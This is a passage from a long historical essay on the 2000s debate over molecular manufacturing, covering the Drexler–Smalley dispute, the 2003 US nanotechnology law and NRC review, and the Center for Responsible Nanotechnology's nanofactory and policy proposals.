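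Drexler expected such reactions to be as reliable as the switches in a computer, because the machinery would keep other molecules away from the reaction site. He based this on transition-state theory, which estimates a reaction's speed from the energy barrier the molecules must cross. But the estimate applied only to "suitably chosen reactants", and Smalley attacked this assumption in his final letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that a designer could then change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

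This was Smalley's best point, and Drexler did not answer it in the exchange. A chemist who wants one molecule can keep changing the method until something works, but a general-purpose factory needs enough reliable reactions to build all its own parts, including the tools that carry out the reactions. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. That refutes the claim that such materials need an unknown chemistry, but growing diamond from a hot gas does not show that a tool can add carbon at one chosen site without affecting neighbouring sites. The writer Steven Edwards later complained that *Nanosystems* gave the size of a manipulator arm as four million atoms but did not say which atoms they were or how anyone would join them.

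Both men also used weak arguments. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but few chemists had examined it closely. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to describe a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council review later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment.

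Smalley and Drexler disagreed less about replicators than either admitted. Smalley was attacking a self-replicating nanobot, while Drexler was now defending a desktop factory without "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", though such a factory could still build another factory. Both also argued about the public's reaction, which has no bearing on whether the machines would work. Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read thirty of their essays, and nearly half of those students assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote to Drexler. Drexler had already warned that false reassurance would fail and leave scientists facing a worse backlash.

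The Foresight Institute claimed progress, announcing that Smalley now agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes for precise chemistry. He had agreed, but in his last letter he insisted that such tools would need a liquid around them and could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". In *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), the journalist Howard Lovy wrote that Smalley sounded like a professor scolding a student, and that the argument was also about "personal pride, reputation and a place in the pantheon".

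Richard Jones, the physicist who had criticised Drexler's designs on his blog, took a third position. In a letter to The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, he argued that biological machines teach different lessons from those Drexler originally drew. They are soft and exploit the constant jostling of molecules, which a rigid machine has to resist. The two agreed in part, because Drexler told Smalley that the first stages would use self-assembly and molecular machines in solution. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later listed both Drexler and Jones among those who thought this "soft" route more promising than moving atoms with microscope tips.

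### Peterson's request to Congress

Foresight wanted a better forum for the dispute than an exchange of letters. On 9 April 2003 Peterson testified to the House Committee on Science alongside Colvin, Ray Kurzweil and the political theorist Langdon Winner. She showed designs for a molecular gear and the tip of a robotic arm, and stressed that nobody could build either yet. Her one request for the bill was that Congress order a feasibility review in which supporters and critics would put their technical cases to "a group of unbiased physicists". The review would work much like the fact forum Drexler had proposed in 1986.

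Peterson called the lack of agreement on feasibility a bottleneck. Until somebody settled the question, she said, there could be neither a funded project to build the machines nor an effective study of their effects on society. She named deliberate abuse, such as mass surveillance or the rapid production of weapons, as the most serious danger.

She also argued that delay could make the technology more dangerous. She said a project begun in 2003 would have to be large and therefore easy to monitor, and cited estimates that it might succeed in ten to fifteen years. If countries waited, better laboratory tools would spread around the world and allow faster development in places that were hard to watch. This is a stronger argument for speed than rivalry alone, because it gives a reason why the same machine might be safer if built earlier. But it works only if the countries running the project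 let others inspect it. Peterson also told Congress that losing the race would be "militarily disastrous", and governments that believe this tend to keep such projects secret.

The bill before the committee that day required regular outside reviews of the federal programme, but no feasibility study. The version the committee sent to the House on 6 May included one, under the heading "Study on molecular manufacturing". The timing suggests that Peterson's request had some effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) would have had reviewers identify the main technical barriers and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

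The House passed the bill the next day by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *H.R. 766—Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The American Institute of Physics's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that support for nanotechnology was almost universal and that the floor debate centred on its possible effects on society.

### From molecular manufacturing to self-assembly

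The Senate passed an amended version on 18 November, the House accepted it two days later, and it became law on 3 December as the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Someone had changed the subject of the feasibility study very late in the process.

| | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
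| Questions | Feasibility, current technology, barriers, relevant research, likely date and research agenda | Feasibility |
| Topics of the safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defences, brain enhancement, artificial intelligence, and the distribution of molecular manufacturing | The same, without the distribution of molecular manufacturing |
| Deadline | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | Both in the first three-yearly review |

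In self-assembly, molecules move randomly until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. The New Atlantis pointed out that the change made the study useless for its original purpose, because chemists had already achieved molecular self-assembly. The safety study still covered self-replicating machines, so Congress had ordered advice on controlling them without asking whether anyone could build them.

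Some people suspected that the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, had the study removed. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" was responsible, but The New Atlantis reported that another Alliance official had already admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to ask for its removal. That admission does not show that the request was decisive. Modzelewski said the study was removed because neither scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

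Some members of Congress had evidently taken those notions seriously. During the final House debate, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." The New Atlantis argued that if Drexler was wrong, his critics should have welcomed a chance to prove it. That would have been the honest course, but companies had a practical reason to avoid an official study. It would have publicized the idea further, and a cautious panel would probably have found the matter uncertain, which would not have reassured a nervous public.

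CRN and others protested that December but did not get the study restored. Nanotechnology Now published their complaint that "self-assembly" was close enough to the original wording "to fool people".

### The National Research Council's answer

The job went to the National Research Council (NRC), the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Its committee of 23 included scientists, executives, a business professor and a lawyer, a much broader group than the panel of physicists Peterson had wanted. The committee could have reported only that self-assembly worked, but it invited Drexler and Merkle to a workshop in Washington in February 2005. It also decided to consider whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision, which was much of the question that Congress had dropped.

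The scientists at the workshop remained divided. Don Eigler of IBM, famous for spelling out the company's name in individual atoms, called molecular manufacturing "speculation," "supposition" and "fantasy" (Keiper, 2005, *Molecules, machines and miracles*). David Berube of the University of South Carolina, who was writing a book on nanotechnology hype, thought molecular manufacturing was at least fifty years away. Jacobstein, the main author of Foresight's Guidelines, also spoke to the committee.

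The committee quickly answered the official question. Self-assembly was feasible for materials and devices, since companies already used it to help make membranes and medical sensors. More complex products were harder because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If a product has 10,000 parts and one part in a thousand goes wrong, only about one product in 22,000 will be perfect. If one part in a million goes wrong, 99 per cent of products will be perfect. The same arithmetic would apply to a factory that places molecules mechanically, so its feasibility depended heavily on error rates that nobody had measured.

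The National Research Council committee wrote that Drexler's arguments for molecular factories used accepted scientific knowledge, and it did not identify an error in them. But a computer model can show that a molecular gear would hold together without showing how to make one, and the proposed structures required "tools that do not yet exist." The committee therefore concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such factories could perform, their error rates, their speed, their energy efficiency, or the best line of research towards them.

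It placed Drexler's work outside both conventional science and conventional engineering, in a tradition of visionary analysis. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's calculations for space travel by rocket, published in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik. It also made a less flattering comparison to studies of space elevators, which would need a cable that nobody knows how to make.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It suggested that they identify the basic experiments on which the long-term goal depended and look for small demonstrations with some immediate value. This advice was sensible and treated Drexler more fairly than Smalley had. Nobody had the tools the machines required, but researchers could work around this by testing one reaction or one tool at a time. However,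 the committee proposed no dedicated programme and gave no date for molecular manufacturing. The House bill would have required a date if the committee had judged the technology feasible.

The committee's treatment of safety is harder to defend. The law had explicitly called for an assessment of standards for self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The committee decided that judging the need for standards on "more futuristic" subjects, including artificial intelligence and topics popular in science fiction, would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", and recommended more research on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. That research was badly needed. But the committee had just found that the limits of molecular manufacturing were unknown, which is a poor reason to treat its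 dangers as merely perceived. As Peterson had described, doubt about feasibility also held up work on the consequences.

Both sides could find support in the review. Drexler's supporters could point out that a national committee had examined his work, had not found it impossible, and had recommended experiments, while sceptics could reply that after twenty years he had neither a demonstration nor a research plan. Smalley had died in October 2005, before the review came out.

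### Drexler's standing

Drexler came out of the dispute with less influence over the field he had made famous. Smalley had written that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 started his interest in nanotechnology, but many of the people who now ran the field wanted nothing to do with Drexler. In emails to Glenn Reynolds, who had helped draft Foresight's Guidelines, Modzelewski dismissed the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief". Even James Von Ehr, who had given money for Foresight's Grand Prize, thought Drexler had hurt himself by fighting publicly with a Nobel laureate.

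The dispute mattered less outside the United States. Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was done there, and said that researchers in China, Korea and Japan were continuing their work regardless. But Foresight had put most of its political effort into Washington, where the argument over grey goo had made association with Drexler a liability.

In 2004, Drexler tried to separate molecular manufacturing from that fear and draw attention to more serious threats, partly through his paper with Chris Phoenix. According to the Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy*, he also wanted a roadmap towards molecular manufacturing. Such a roadmap might supply the research plan that the NRC committee found missing two years later.

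## The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and its policy proposals, 2002 to 2006

CRN began with an exchange of emails between Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, CRN's director of research, who wrote the 2004 paper with Drexler. Phoenix was a software engineer in Arizona. Treder lived in New York and had worked in business and for non-profits. In about May 2002 Phoenix sent Treder his research on how quickly molecular nanotechnology might develop, and Treder replied with an email headed "Holy hell!" They founded CRN that December. They had still never met when Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003) profiled them the following May.

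The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was much smaller than Foresight. It relied on volunteers and small donations, and Drexler was an adviser. It operated as an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, so its founders did not have to set up their own. Although it had only two founders, CRN promised in its founding announcement to research the political, economic, military, humanitarian and technological issues raised by nanotechnology.

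Phoenix and Treder accepted Drexler's case that the machines were feasible, and concentrated on what people would do with them. They also expected the machines soon. In August 2003 Phoenix wrote in a Federation of American Scientists publication that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). James Von Ehr of Zyvex told Semiconductor Digest that it looked a decade or more away. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides dismissed talk of early nanofactories as "nonsense" and thought assemblers might never be possible. Ten years was certainly too short, since by December 2026 nobody had built even the basic tool that Phoenix's factory required.

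CRN wanted the technology developed, preferably by a single international programme. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, CRN's founders said that by "responsible" they meant that governments should prevent a new arms race and economic chaos, stop any one country, bloc or company from monopolising the technology, share the benefits widely and regulate the environmental effects. Some of these aims conflict, and most of CRN's policy work was an attempt to reconcile them.

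### A factory on a table

In Drexler's 1986 book, assemblers the size of bacteria build products. A nanofactory instead holds its tools, which Phoenix called fabricators, in fixed positions inside a box. The fabricators get their power, instructions and raw material from the box, much as machines on a factory floor get theirs from the factory, and they cannot work outside it.

The tools have to be tiny because small machines make their own weight in product far faster than large ones. Phoenix (2005) explained in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* that shrinking a tool tenfold cuts its mass by a factor of 1,000 and lets it work about ten times as fast, so it can process its own mass 10,000 times sooner. A two-kilogram probe microscope placing ten carbon atoms a second would need about 10²⁵ seconds to process its own mass, far longer than the age of the universe. A version a million times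 smaller would need about ten seconds. Phoenix gave 100 seconds because he started from a number ten times too high, but the error hardly affects the argument.

A single fabricator working at a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to produce a gram. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) therefore describes how to combine the output of a vast number of fabricators. Each one builds a cube 200 nanometres across, called a nanoblock, which contains up to 1.4 billion atoms and has room for a simple computer processor or a set of motors. Machinery then presses eight nanoblocks together to make a cube twice as wide, eight of those to make the next size, and so on. After nineteen rounds, the cube is 10.5 centimetres across and contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ nanoblocks. The blocks lock together mechanically, so only the fabricators need to do chemistry. A product can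 also unfold after it leaves the factory, so it can be larger than the factory itself.

With so many parts, some will always be broken, because background radiation can wreck machinery this small. Phoenix estimated that a fabricator had a 0.024 per cent chance of failing in a year. A group of eight with no spare stops working if any one of them fails, so its chance of stopping is about 0.19 per cent. With a ninth fabricator as a spare, the group stops only if two fail, and the chance of that is about two in a million. If nine such groups then do the work of eight, the chance of failure falls below two in ten billion. Phoenix calculated that three levels of spares would be enough for the whole factory, and used four to be safe.

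| Feature | Phoenix's estimate |
|---|---|
| Size | 94 × 92 × 41 centimetres |
| Mass without coolant | 9.4 kilograms |
| Output | 4 kilograms of diamond-like material every three hours |
| Power | About 200 kilowatts |
| Time to build a duplicate | Three or four production cycles, or 9 to 12 hours |
| Minimum time from first fabricator to full-sized factory | About 40 days |

The last two rows depend on the three-hour cycle, which is the least certain number in the design. Ralph Merkle had calculated that an assembler he had designed would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms, but that its mechanism could run ten times faster with a better way of sending it instructions. Phoenix assumed this improvement and estimated about three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". The 40-day figure also depends on each of some fifty intermediate factories working the first time.

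The design assumed a working fabricator. Phoenix did not consider the fabricator's chemistry in detail, though this was where Smalley had attacked Drexler, so the paper did little to show that nanofactories were possible. Phoenix instead estimated the time between the first fabricator and the first tabletop factory at perhaps a few weeks. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder took this as a warning that the technology might arrive before anyone was ready to control it. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," he said, and he expected each factory to make ten thousand more "pretty quickly".

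If each copy took twelve hours, one factory could become 10,000 in less than a week. But 10,000 of them would draw two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A blogger writing as selenite0 made a similar objection in 2004. He thought the basic design could work, but somebody would also have to build each new factory a power supply and a cooling plant that could keep it ice cold. He also calculated that moving the blocks through the factory would take 23 minutes, not the few seconds Phoenix had allowed, and he expected the first self-copying factory to be slow and uncompetitive.

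Phoenix replied that the factory could make light, powerful motors and cooling equipment for itself, though he admitted he had not calculated the mass of the cooling equipment. His stronger reply was that "even a year is *not* enough time to make policy". If the extra equipment lengthened each copying cycle from twelve hours to a month, making 10,000 factories would take a little over a year, and few international treaties are negotiated that fast. The objection weakens the most dramatic forecasts, but governments would still face a serious problem if somebody can build the first fabricator.

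### Why grey goo moved down the list

In April 2003 CRN announced a list of eleven separate risks, which Phoenix described as preliminary (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers*, 2003). The list included grey goo, but this had become less of a concern because a fabricator fixed inside a box lacks nearly everything a runaway replicator would need. CRN even said that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident", in a passage quoted at length in *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006). "Absolutely" is too strong for machines that nobody has built, but such an accident looks very unlikely.

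CRN thought someone might build grey goo on purpose, perhaps for blackmail. It also worried that hobbyists might do so, since people release computer viruses for no obvious gain. But *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) called grey goo "a feeble weapon compared to what could be designed".

They considered an arms race the most serious risk. *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page in the press kit of the news site Nanotechnology Now, argues that nanotechnology weapons would be easier than nuclear bombs to use and to develop in secret, but harder to stockpile because they would become obsolete almost immediately. Nuclear rivals can keep their arsenals for decades and be fairly sure they still deter each other, but a government whose weapons might be worthless next month has a reason to use them now. This argument is incomplete, because existing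 nuclear arsenals might also deter an attack with the new weapons. They would fail only if the attacker could find and disable them first, which cheap, tiny surveillance machines might make possible.

Cheap weapons are dangerous even without a race between states. A factory that makes four kilograms of weapons every three hours would produce 32 kilograms a day, and a thousand such factories would produce 32 tonnes. The weapons would not need to copy themselves. Criminals and terrorists could use the same factories, and the press kit leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It predicts that some attacks would succeed either way, because even good defences would not protect everyone equally.

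In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder warned that factories able to make almost anything locally would remove much of the trade that gives countries a reason to avoid fighting one another. He used China as an example. Its government might welcome the technology as a way to reduce poverty and pollution, but its economy depended on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment. If foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods, the turmoil could lead to violence. Treder's argument is more convincing about the transition to nanotechnology than about the world after it, since people who can make their own goods cheaply need export earnings less.

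Surveillance was on the list because a nanofactory could make huge numbers of spying devices too small to notice. Governments might justify using them as a way to catch people misusing nanofactories.

Black markets were CRN's hardest problem. If governments restricted the factories too tightly, people would want illegal ones, and a smuggler could use a single unrestricted factory to make more, which is not possible with a smuggled gun. The dealers who supplied ordinary people with forbidden goods would also supply criminals, and governments would respond with more repression, which would increase demand. Strict control could therefore eventually put weapons in too many hands, just as loose control would.

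### Restricted factories and approved designs

Phoenix and Treder answered with "Safe Utilization", published in January 2003 and revised that December. Most earlier writers had argued about how tightly to control the technology as a whole. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, for example, Reynolds considered banning it or restricting it to the military. Phoenix and Treder treated the factory and its products as separate problems. They argued that a nanofactory needed strict control because it could make weapons or more nanofactories, but that a car made by one was no more likely to turn into grey goo than a steel car. Governments could therefore let every household have a factory if it made only approved products.

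The simplest version would have a fixed list of designs built into the machine. That would be fairly reliable but not very useful, and somebody might still take the factory apart and reprogram it. Phoenix and Treder preferred to connect every factory permanently to a central controller. The factory would need the controller's permission before making anything, report its condition and disable itself for good if it lost the connection. The controller would track each factory's location, so it could apply local laws. It could also shut down a whole model if someone found a flaw in it.

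New designs were the difficult part, because a locked factory limited to a few old products would waste most of the technology's value. Phoenix and Treder proposed letting people design freely with standard building blocks about a thousand atoms on a side, roughly the size of Phoenix's nanoblocks. A block might hold a motor or a small computer. As long as no block contained tools for placing molecules, nobody could combine the blocks into a new nanofactory, whatever the design.

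Suppose an engineer in Kenya designs an irrigation pump from these blocks. The design software checks how much energy the pump can store, how strong it is and how much computing power it contains, and finds nothing alarming. The engineer adds a licence fee, and the controller puts the design in a worldwide catalogue with a digital signature. When a farmer in Peru asks for a pump, the local factory checks the signature and builds it. If anyone has changed the file, the signature does not match and the factory does not build the pump. If the engineer added a filter that grips individual molecules and sorts them, people would have to review that version, because a machine that can handle molecules might help someone build an illegal factory.

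Designs could carry other conditions. A factory might make some medical tools only at a doctor's request, and an unfinished design only for its inventor. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely use a suitably limited design program to invent robots. They concluded that the controls on the factory could be "virtually unbreakable".

### Theft, rivals and the administrator

That conclusion is hard to accept, because Phoenix and Treder themselves wrote that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. With most locks, a small failure rate causes little harm, but an unrestricted factory could be used to make more. If 100 million households had a nanofactory and one owner in ten million defeated the lock each year, there would be about ten unrestricted factories after a year. By Phoenix's estimate of the copying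 time, each could become thousands within a week.

Phoenix and Treder cited smart cards and mobile phones as evidence that the cryptography worked. It works against someone who can only listen to the signal, but the owner of a nanofactory also has the hardware and can try to change the part that checks the signature. They also mentioned that similar methods would soon protect music and films, but hackers had already broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the discs went on sale. The permanent connection helps because a factory could report tampering while it was happening. They expected the police to arrest the culprit immediately, but the police would have to be nearby and willing, and neither is likely if the culprit is the local government.

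A thief could also attack the controller. Anyone who stole the secret key used to sign designs could approve a weapon design that every factory in the world would accept. The shutdown command would be nearly as valuable to an enemy. The paper recommends careful attention to security while the first factory is being developed, but does not address either kind of theft.

Rival programmes are a harder problem. Phoenix and Treder wrote that once one group had built a nanofactory, a second project would be "both far easier and far more dangerous than the original". They wanted to make the restricted factory widely available so that nobody would have much reason to start another project. This might satisfy people who wanted cheap goods, but it would do little for a state that wanted weapons the controller would not approve. It would also give other states a new motive to build their own factories,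 because a country that relied on restricted ones for its food machinery, medicine and transport would be at the mercy of whoever could switch them off.

CRN's single international programme was meant to reduce this fear by giving every country a share in the technology. But the programme would be a monopoly. Its controller would know what each factory made and where, and could approve surveillance devices or weapons for its own use. The abstract of *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a later book chapter by Treder and Phoenix, listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers and said that some form of international regulation might be necessary.

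"Safe Utilization" calls for "competent administration", which is not the same as honest administration, and leaves the details to later papers. Dividing the signing key among several governments would make abuse harder, because none could approve a design alone, but it would also let any of them block a product that others urgently needed. The scheme protects best against careless owners and ordinary criminals and least against governments, even though CRN considered an arms race between governments the greatest danger.

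### "Safe Exponential Manufacturing"

Phoenix and Drexler published their joint paper in June 2004 in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the Institute of Physics in London. They distinguished exponential manufacturing from self-copying machines, two ideas that people had treated as one since 1986. In exponential manufacturing, a production system can make more production systems, so capacity doubles repeatedly. Drexler had first imagined this happening through small machines that each copied themselves, but he and Phoenix argued that a factory could expand in the same way without them. Tools in one factory could make the parts of the next while a computer outside directed the work, and neither factory would need to move, feed on natural materials or evolve.

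Phoenix and Drexler also thought the factory would be more efficient, because its tools would not have to carry everything needed to operate independently. Developers would not have to build a replicator along the way, since the early machines would be tools that could not operate alone. This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but growth could still be fast, because a nanofactory that can make another in half a day still copies itself in the ordinary sense.

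In passages that Freitas quotes, Phoenix and Drexler said that someone could build dangerous replicators "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments should prohibit anything resembling them. They thought weapons that did not copy themselves would be easier to build and more likely to attract money, so the subject belonged with military competition and arms control.

Most readers learned of the argument through headlines. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), and the first sentence used the word "admit" for Drexler's statement that self-replicating machines were not vital. Foresight said he had calmed fears. The BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'", and Nanotechweb said that Drexler had called the fears obsolete. A famous man changing his mind was a simpler story than Phoenix's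 warning, also in the press release, that nanofactories could make "powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity".

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that some of the coverage was incoherent. The *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that a far more serious danger was the possibility of powerful new weapons. He pointed out that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to drop small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. His 1992 book did describe a factory instead, but he had done too little to correct the popular image afterwards. He said that if he could start again he would describe desktop factories sooner and choose a duller name than "grey goo", suggesting "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

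CRN and Drexler had hoped to shift attention from an unlikely accident to deliberate abuse. The headlines drew attention away from the accident but not towards abuse, so someone who read only the headlines would probably have concluded that there was less to worry about.

### Thirty studies and an audience in Washington

CRN knew that its conclusions depended on technical estimates that few people accepted, and it drew up a list of thirty "essential studies" to test them. MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, an entry in an online catalogue of teaching materials, describes five groups of studies. They cover fundamental theory, what the technology might be able to do, bootstrapping (getting from the first crude tools to a full factory), the capabilities of the products, and policy.

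Phoenix's 2005 paper illustrates the technical questions. He asked how much effort each route to molecular manufacturing would take, how fast and expensive the resulting factory would be, and how small a mechanical part could be before heat or quantum effects made it useless. He also asked how an engineer could design parts that remain reliable at that size, when random molecular motion shakes them and surfaces stick together. He said nobody had studied this last question. The answer would matter to Drexler's supporters and to critics such as Richard Jones, who doubted that rigid machines were the right approach at this scale.

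CRN wanted researchers to work on all thirty studies in parallel. Phoenix and Treder thought the technology might come too quickly to follow the usual order of settling whether the machines are possible before paying for work on their consequences. Their approach makes sense for questions that need long preparation, such as how to verify a treaty, but less so for detailed rules, because the right rules for a factory that copies itself in twelve hours might be wrong for one that takes a year.

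No institution took up the whole programme, though some existing work covered parts of it. In June 2005 Treder wrote that there had been nothing "approaching an adequate study of these matters", and described what the thirty studies would achieve "if conducted" (IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?*).

| Group | Closest work by the end of 2006 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental theory | The National Research Council's review | Which reactions would work, and how reliably |
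| Technological capabilities | Phoenix's nanofactory design | Whether anyone could build a fabricator |
| Bootstrapping | Phoenix's 40-day minimum | How long testing and redesign would take |
| Product capabilities | Estimates by Drexler and CRN | Independent checks |
| Policy | CRN's own proposals | Who would run the controls, and how to stop rivals |

The National Research Council had refused to assess the more distant dangers, so the policy group got the least outside help. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the field and found that only a few small non-profits had worked explicitly on the technology and its policy, and that academics had paid it little direct attention. It also doubted that policy research would be very effective while experts disagreed about feasibility. CRN had hoped the thirty studies would resolve that disagreement, but the disagreement also gave funders a reason not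 to fund the studies.

CRN did get some official hearings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing the possible environmental effects of nanotechnology and invited Phoenix to join a panel before its Science Advisory Board on 11 December 2003, according to Treder's *CRN Makes Presentation to EPA*. The board had planned a one-day workshop on emerging topics that month (EPA, *Notification of a Workshop on Environmental Protection*, 2003). Phoenix could tell the EPA about nanofactories, but the agency had no authority over CRN's main concerns, arms races and the collapse of trade.

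The invitation from the National Academy of Sciences was more promising, because the National Research Council's review committee had to report to Congress. Phoenix presented an early draft of his paper to the committee in February 2005. He described three milestones. The first was precise control of molecular construction, which he thought laboratories had almost achieved. The second was a system that could build more systems like itself, and the third was a factory that could combine their output into large products. He cited a machine made of DNA that could select and join short strands in a chosen order, and experiments in which researchers moved single silicon atoms. Those are real achievements, but they are far from the second milestone.

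Phoenix's presentation left the route more open than his 2003 design had. He considered machines made from folded polymers, solids built up in liquid, and diamond-like machines that work in a vacuum, so the committee no longer had to accept one particular chemistry. The smaller experiments he proposed could begin at once. Foresight Institute's *Molecular manufacturing step by step* carried CRN's announcement that such studies "can and should be initiated today".

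### Freitas against a ban

Some critics thought governments should prevent molecular manufacturing altogether. In 2002 Sean Howard argued in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* for an "inner space treaty", and Bill Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous work. Freitas answered them in a 2006 paper subtitled "Too Dangerous to Allow?", which CRN also released among the first essays from its new Task Force (*New nanotechnology analysis* (2006)).

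Freitas repeated his earlier argument that a ban on molecular manufacturing would fail and would mainly hold back defenders. He expected governments to grade its tools and products by risk, as they do with ordinary technology, where anyone can fly a kite, pilots need licences, and only a few states have intercontinental missiles. He would ban any replicator that could survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources.

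The comparison shows that society can permit one use of a technology and forbid another, but it works less well for a general-purpose factory. Nobody can turn a kite into a missile, but an unlocked nanofactory that makes kites could also make missile parts. Freitas's graded rules would therefore need something like the lock in "Safe Utilization", and would share its weaknesses.

Freitas also argued that people already had long experience with replicators. Farmers raise animals and crops, brewers use yeast, and in 1982 Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Capsules of live bacteria sell for one to two ten-billionths of a dollar per microbe. Self-copying is not frightening in itself, but these organisms share an evolutionary history with the things that eat or infect them. Freitas conceded that invasive species can do severe damage before an ecosystem adapts.

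Freitas was also optimistic about accidents. He compared the response to firefighting, where a kitchen extinguisher deals with a burning pan, sprinklers with a hotel fire, and aircraft with a forest fire. But fire services are skilled partly because they have fought thousands of small fires, and the first serious outbreak of an artificial replicator might also be the largest, with no smaller ones to practise on. In 2000 Freitas had calculated that defending against one kind of attack would require tens of thousands of tonnes of machines to be in place before it began. He did not say in his 2006 paper who would pay for them.

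The paper deals mainly with replicators and leaves other nanotechnology weapons to other writers. It makes a reasonable case that a total ban would be a poor way to prevent grey goo. But by then CRN thought the greater danger was a war fought with weapons that could not copy themselves, and a ban on dangerous replicators would leave all those weapons legal.

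## CRN's Task Force and its eight scenarios, 2005 to 2008

Phoenix and Treder had written most of CRN's policy proposals themselves, but in August 2005 they formed a Global Task Force to help them draw up recommendations for using molecular manufacturing safely. ScienceBlog's *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano’s Societal Implications* lists the charter members as Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, the novelist David Brin and Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research network. By then Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International joined as organisations, and within months the Task Force had more than sixty members.

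Treder wanted to define the dangers before recommending anything, so members wrote about what worried them most. *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a journal of the Collegium Basilea in Switzerland, published eleven of their essays in March 2006 and eleven more in May. The first set included essays on policing, human enhancement and whether AI was near a "takeoff point". The second set, listed in Foresight Institute's *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN*, had more on economics and poor countries.

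### Disagreements in the essays

Robert Freitas wrote three of the twenty-two papers, including "What Price Freedom?" and "Too Dangerous to Allow?". "Too Dangerous to Allow?" argues for government regulation instead of a total ban. Freitas expected some people to break the rules, and cited a journalist's account of an Austrian programmer who had put a free virus-writing program on his website. Visitors could name a virus, choose what it should destroy, and get a malicious program without knowing how to write one. Freitas thought the best response to such people was closer monitoring, with defences already in place.

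Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, doubted that governments would be in charge. In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), he argued that companies had produced nearly every important technology of the past few decades, while government programmes on cancer, AIDS, space travel and fusion had failed "totally or almost totally". That is unfair to AIDS research, since public money had helped produce the drugs that made HIV a manageable disease. But a company was at least as likely as a government to build the first nanofactory, and CRN's plan for a single international programme did not adequately address that possibility.

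Vassar concluded that a rational company might well hide its success in building a nanofactory. It would go on paying for nanofactory research for years afterward, so that rivals would think the machine very expensive to develop. It would fund this by borrowing and by selling diamonds and slightly better computers as if they were by-products of the research. Customers in poor countries would get cheaper goods, with position sensors that stopped the goods from working elsewhere. No employee would know enough to build a nanofactory alone, and a stolen one could destroy itself. Vassar also suggested that the company might break regulations that slowed it down and use lawyers to delay the fines.

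This might keep nanofactories away from armies and criminals for a while, but it would leave the machines with a company that deceived its lenders and ignored inconvenient laws. Vassar assumed that the owners would take the worst risks seriously.

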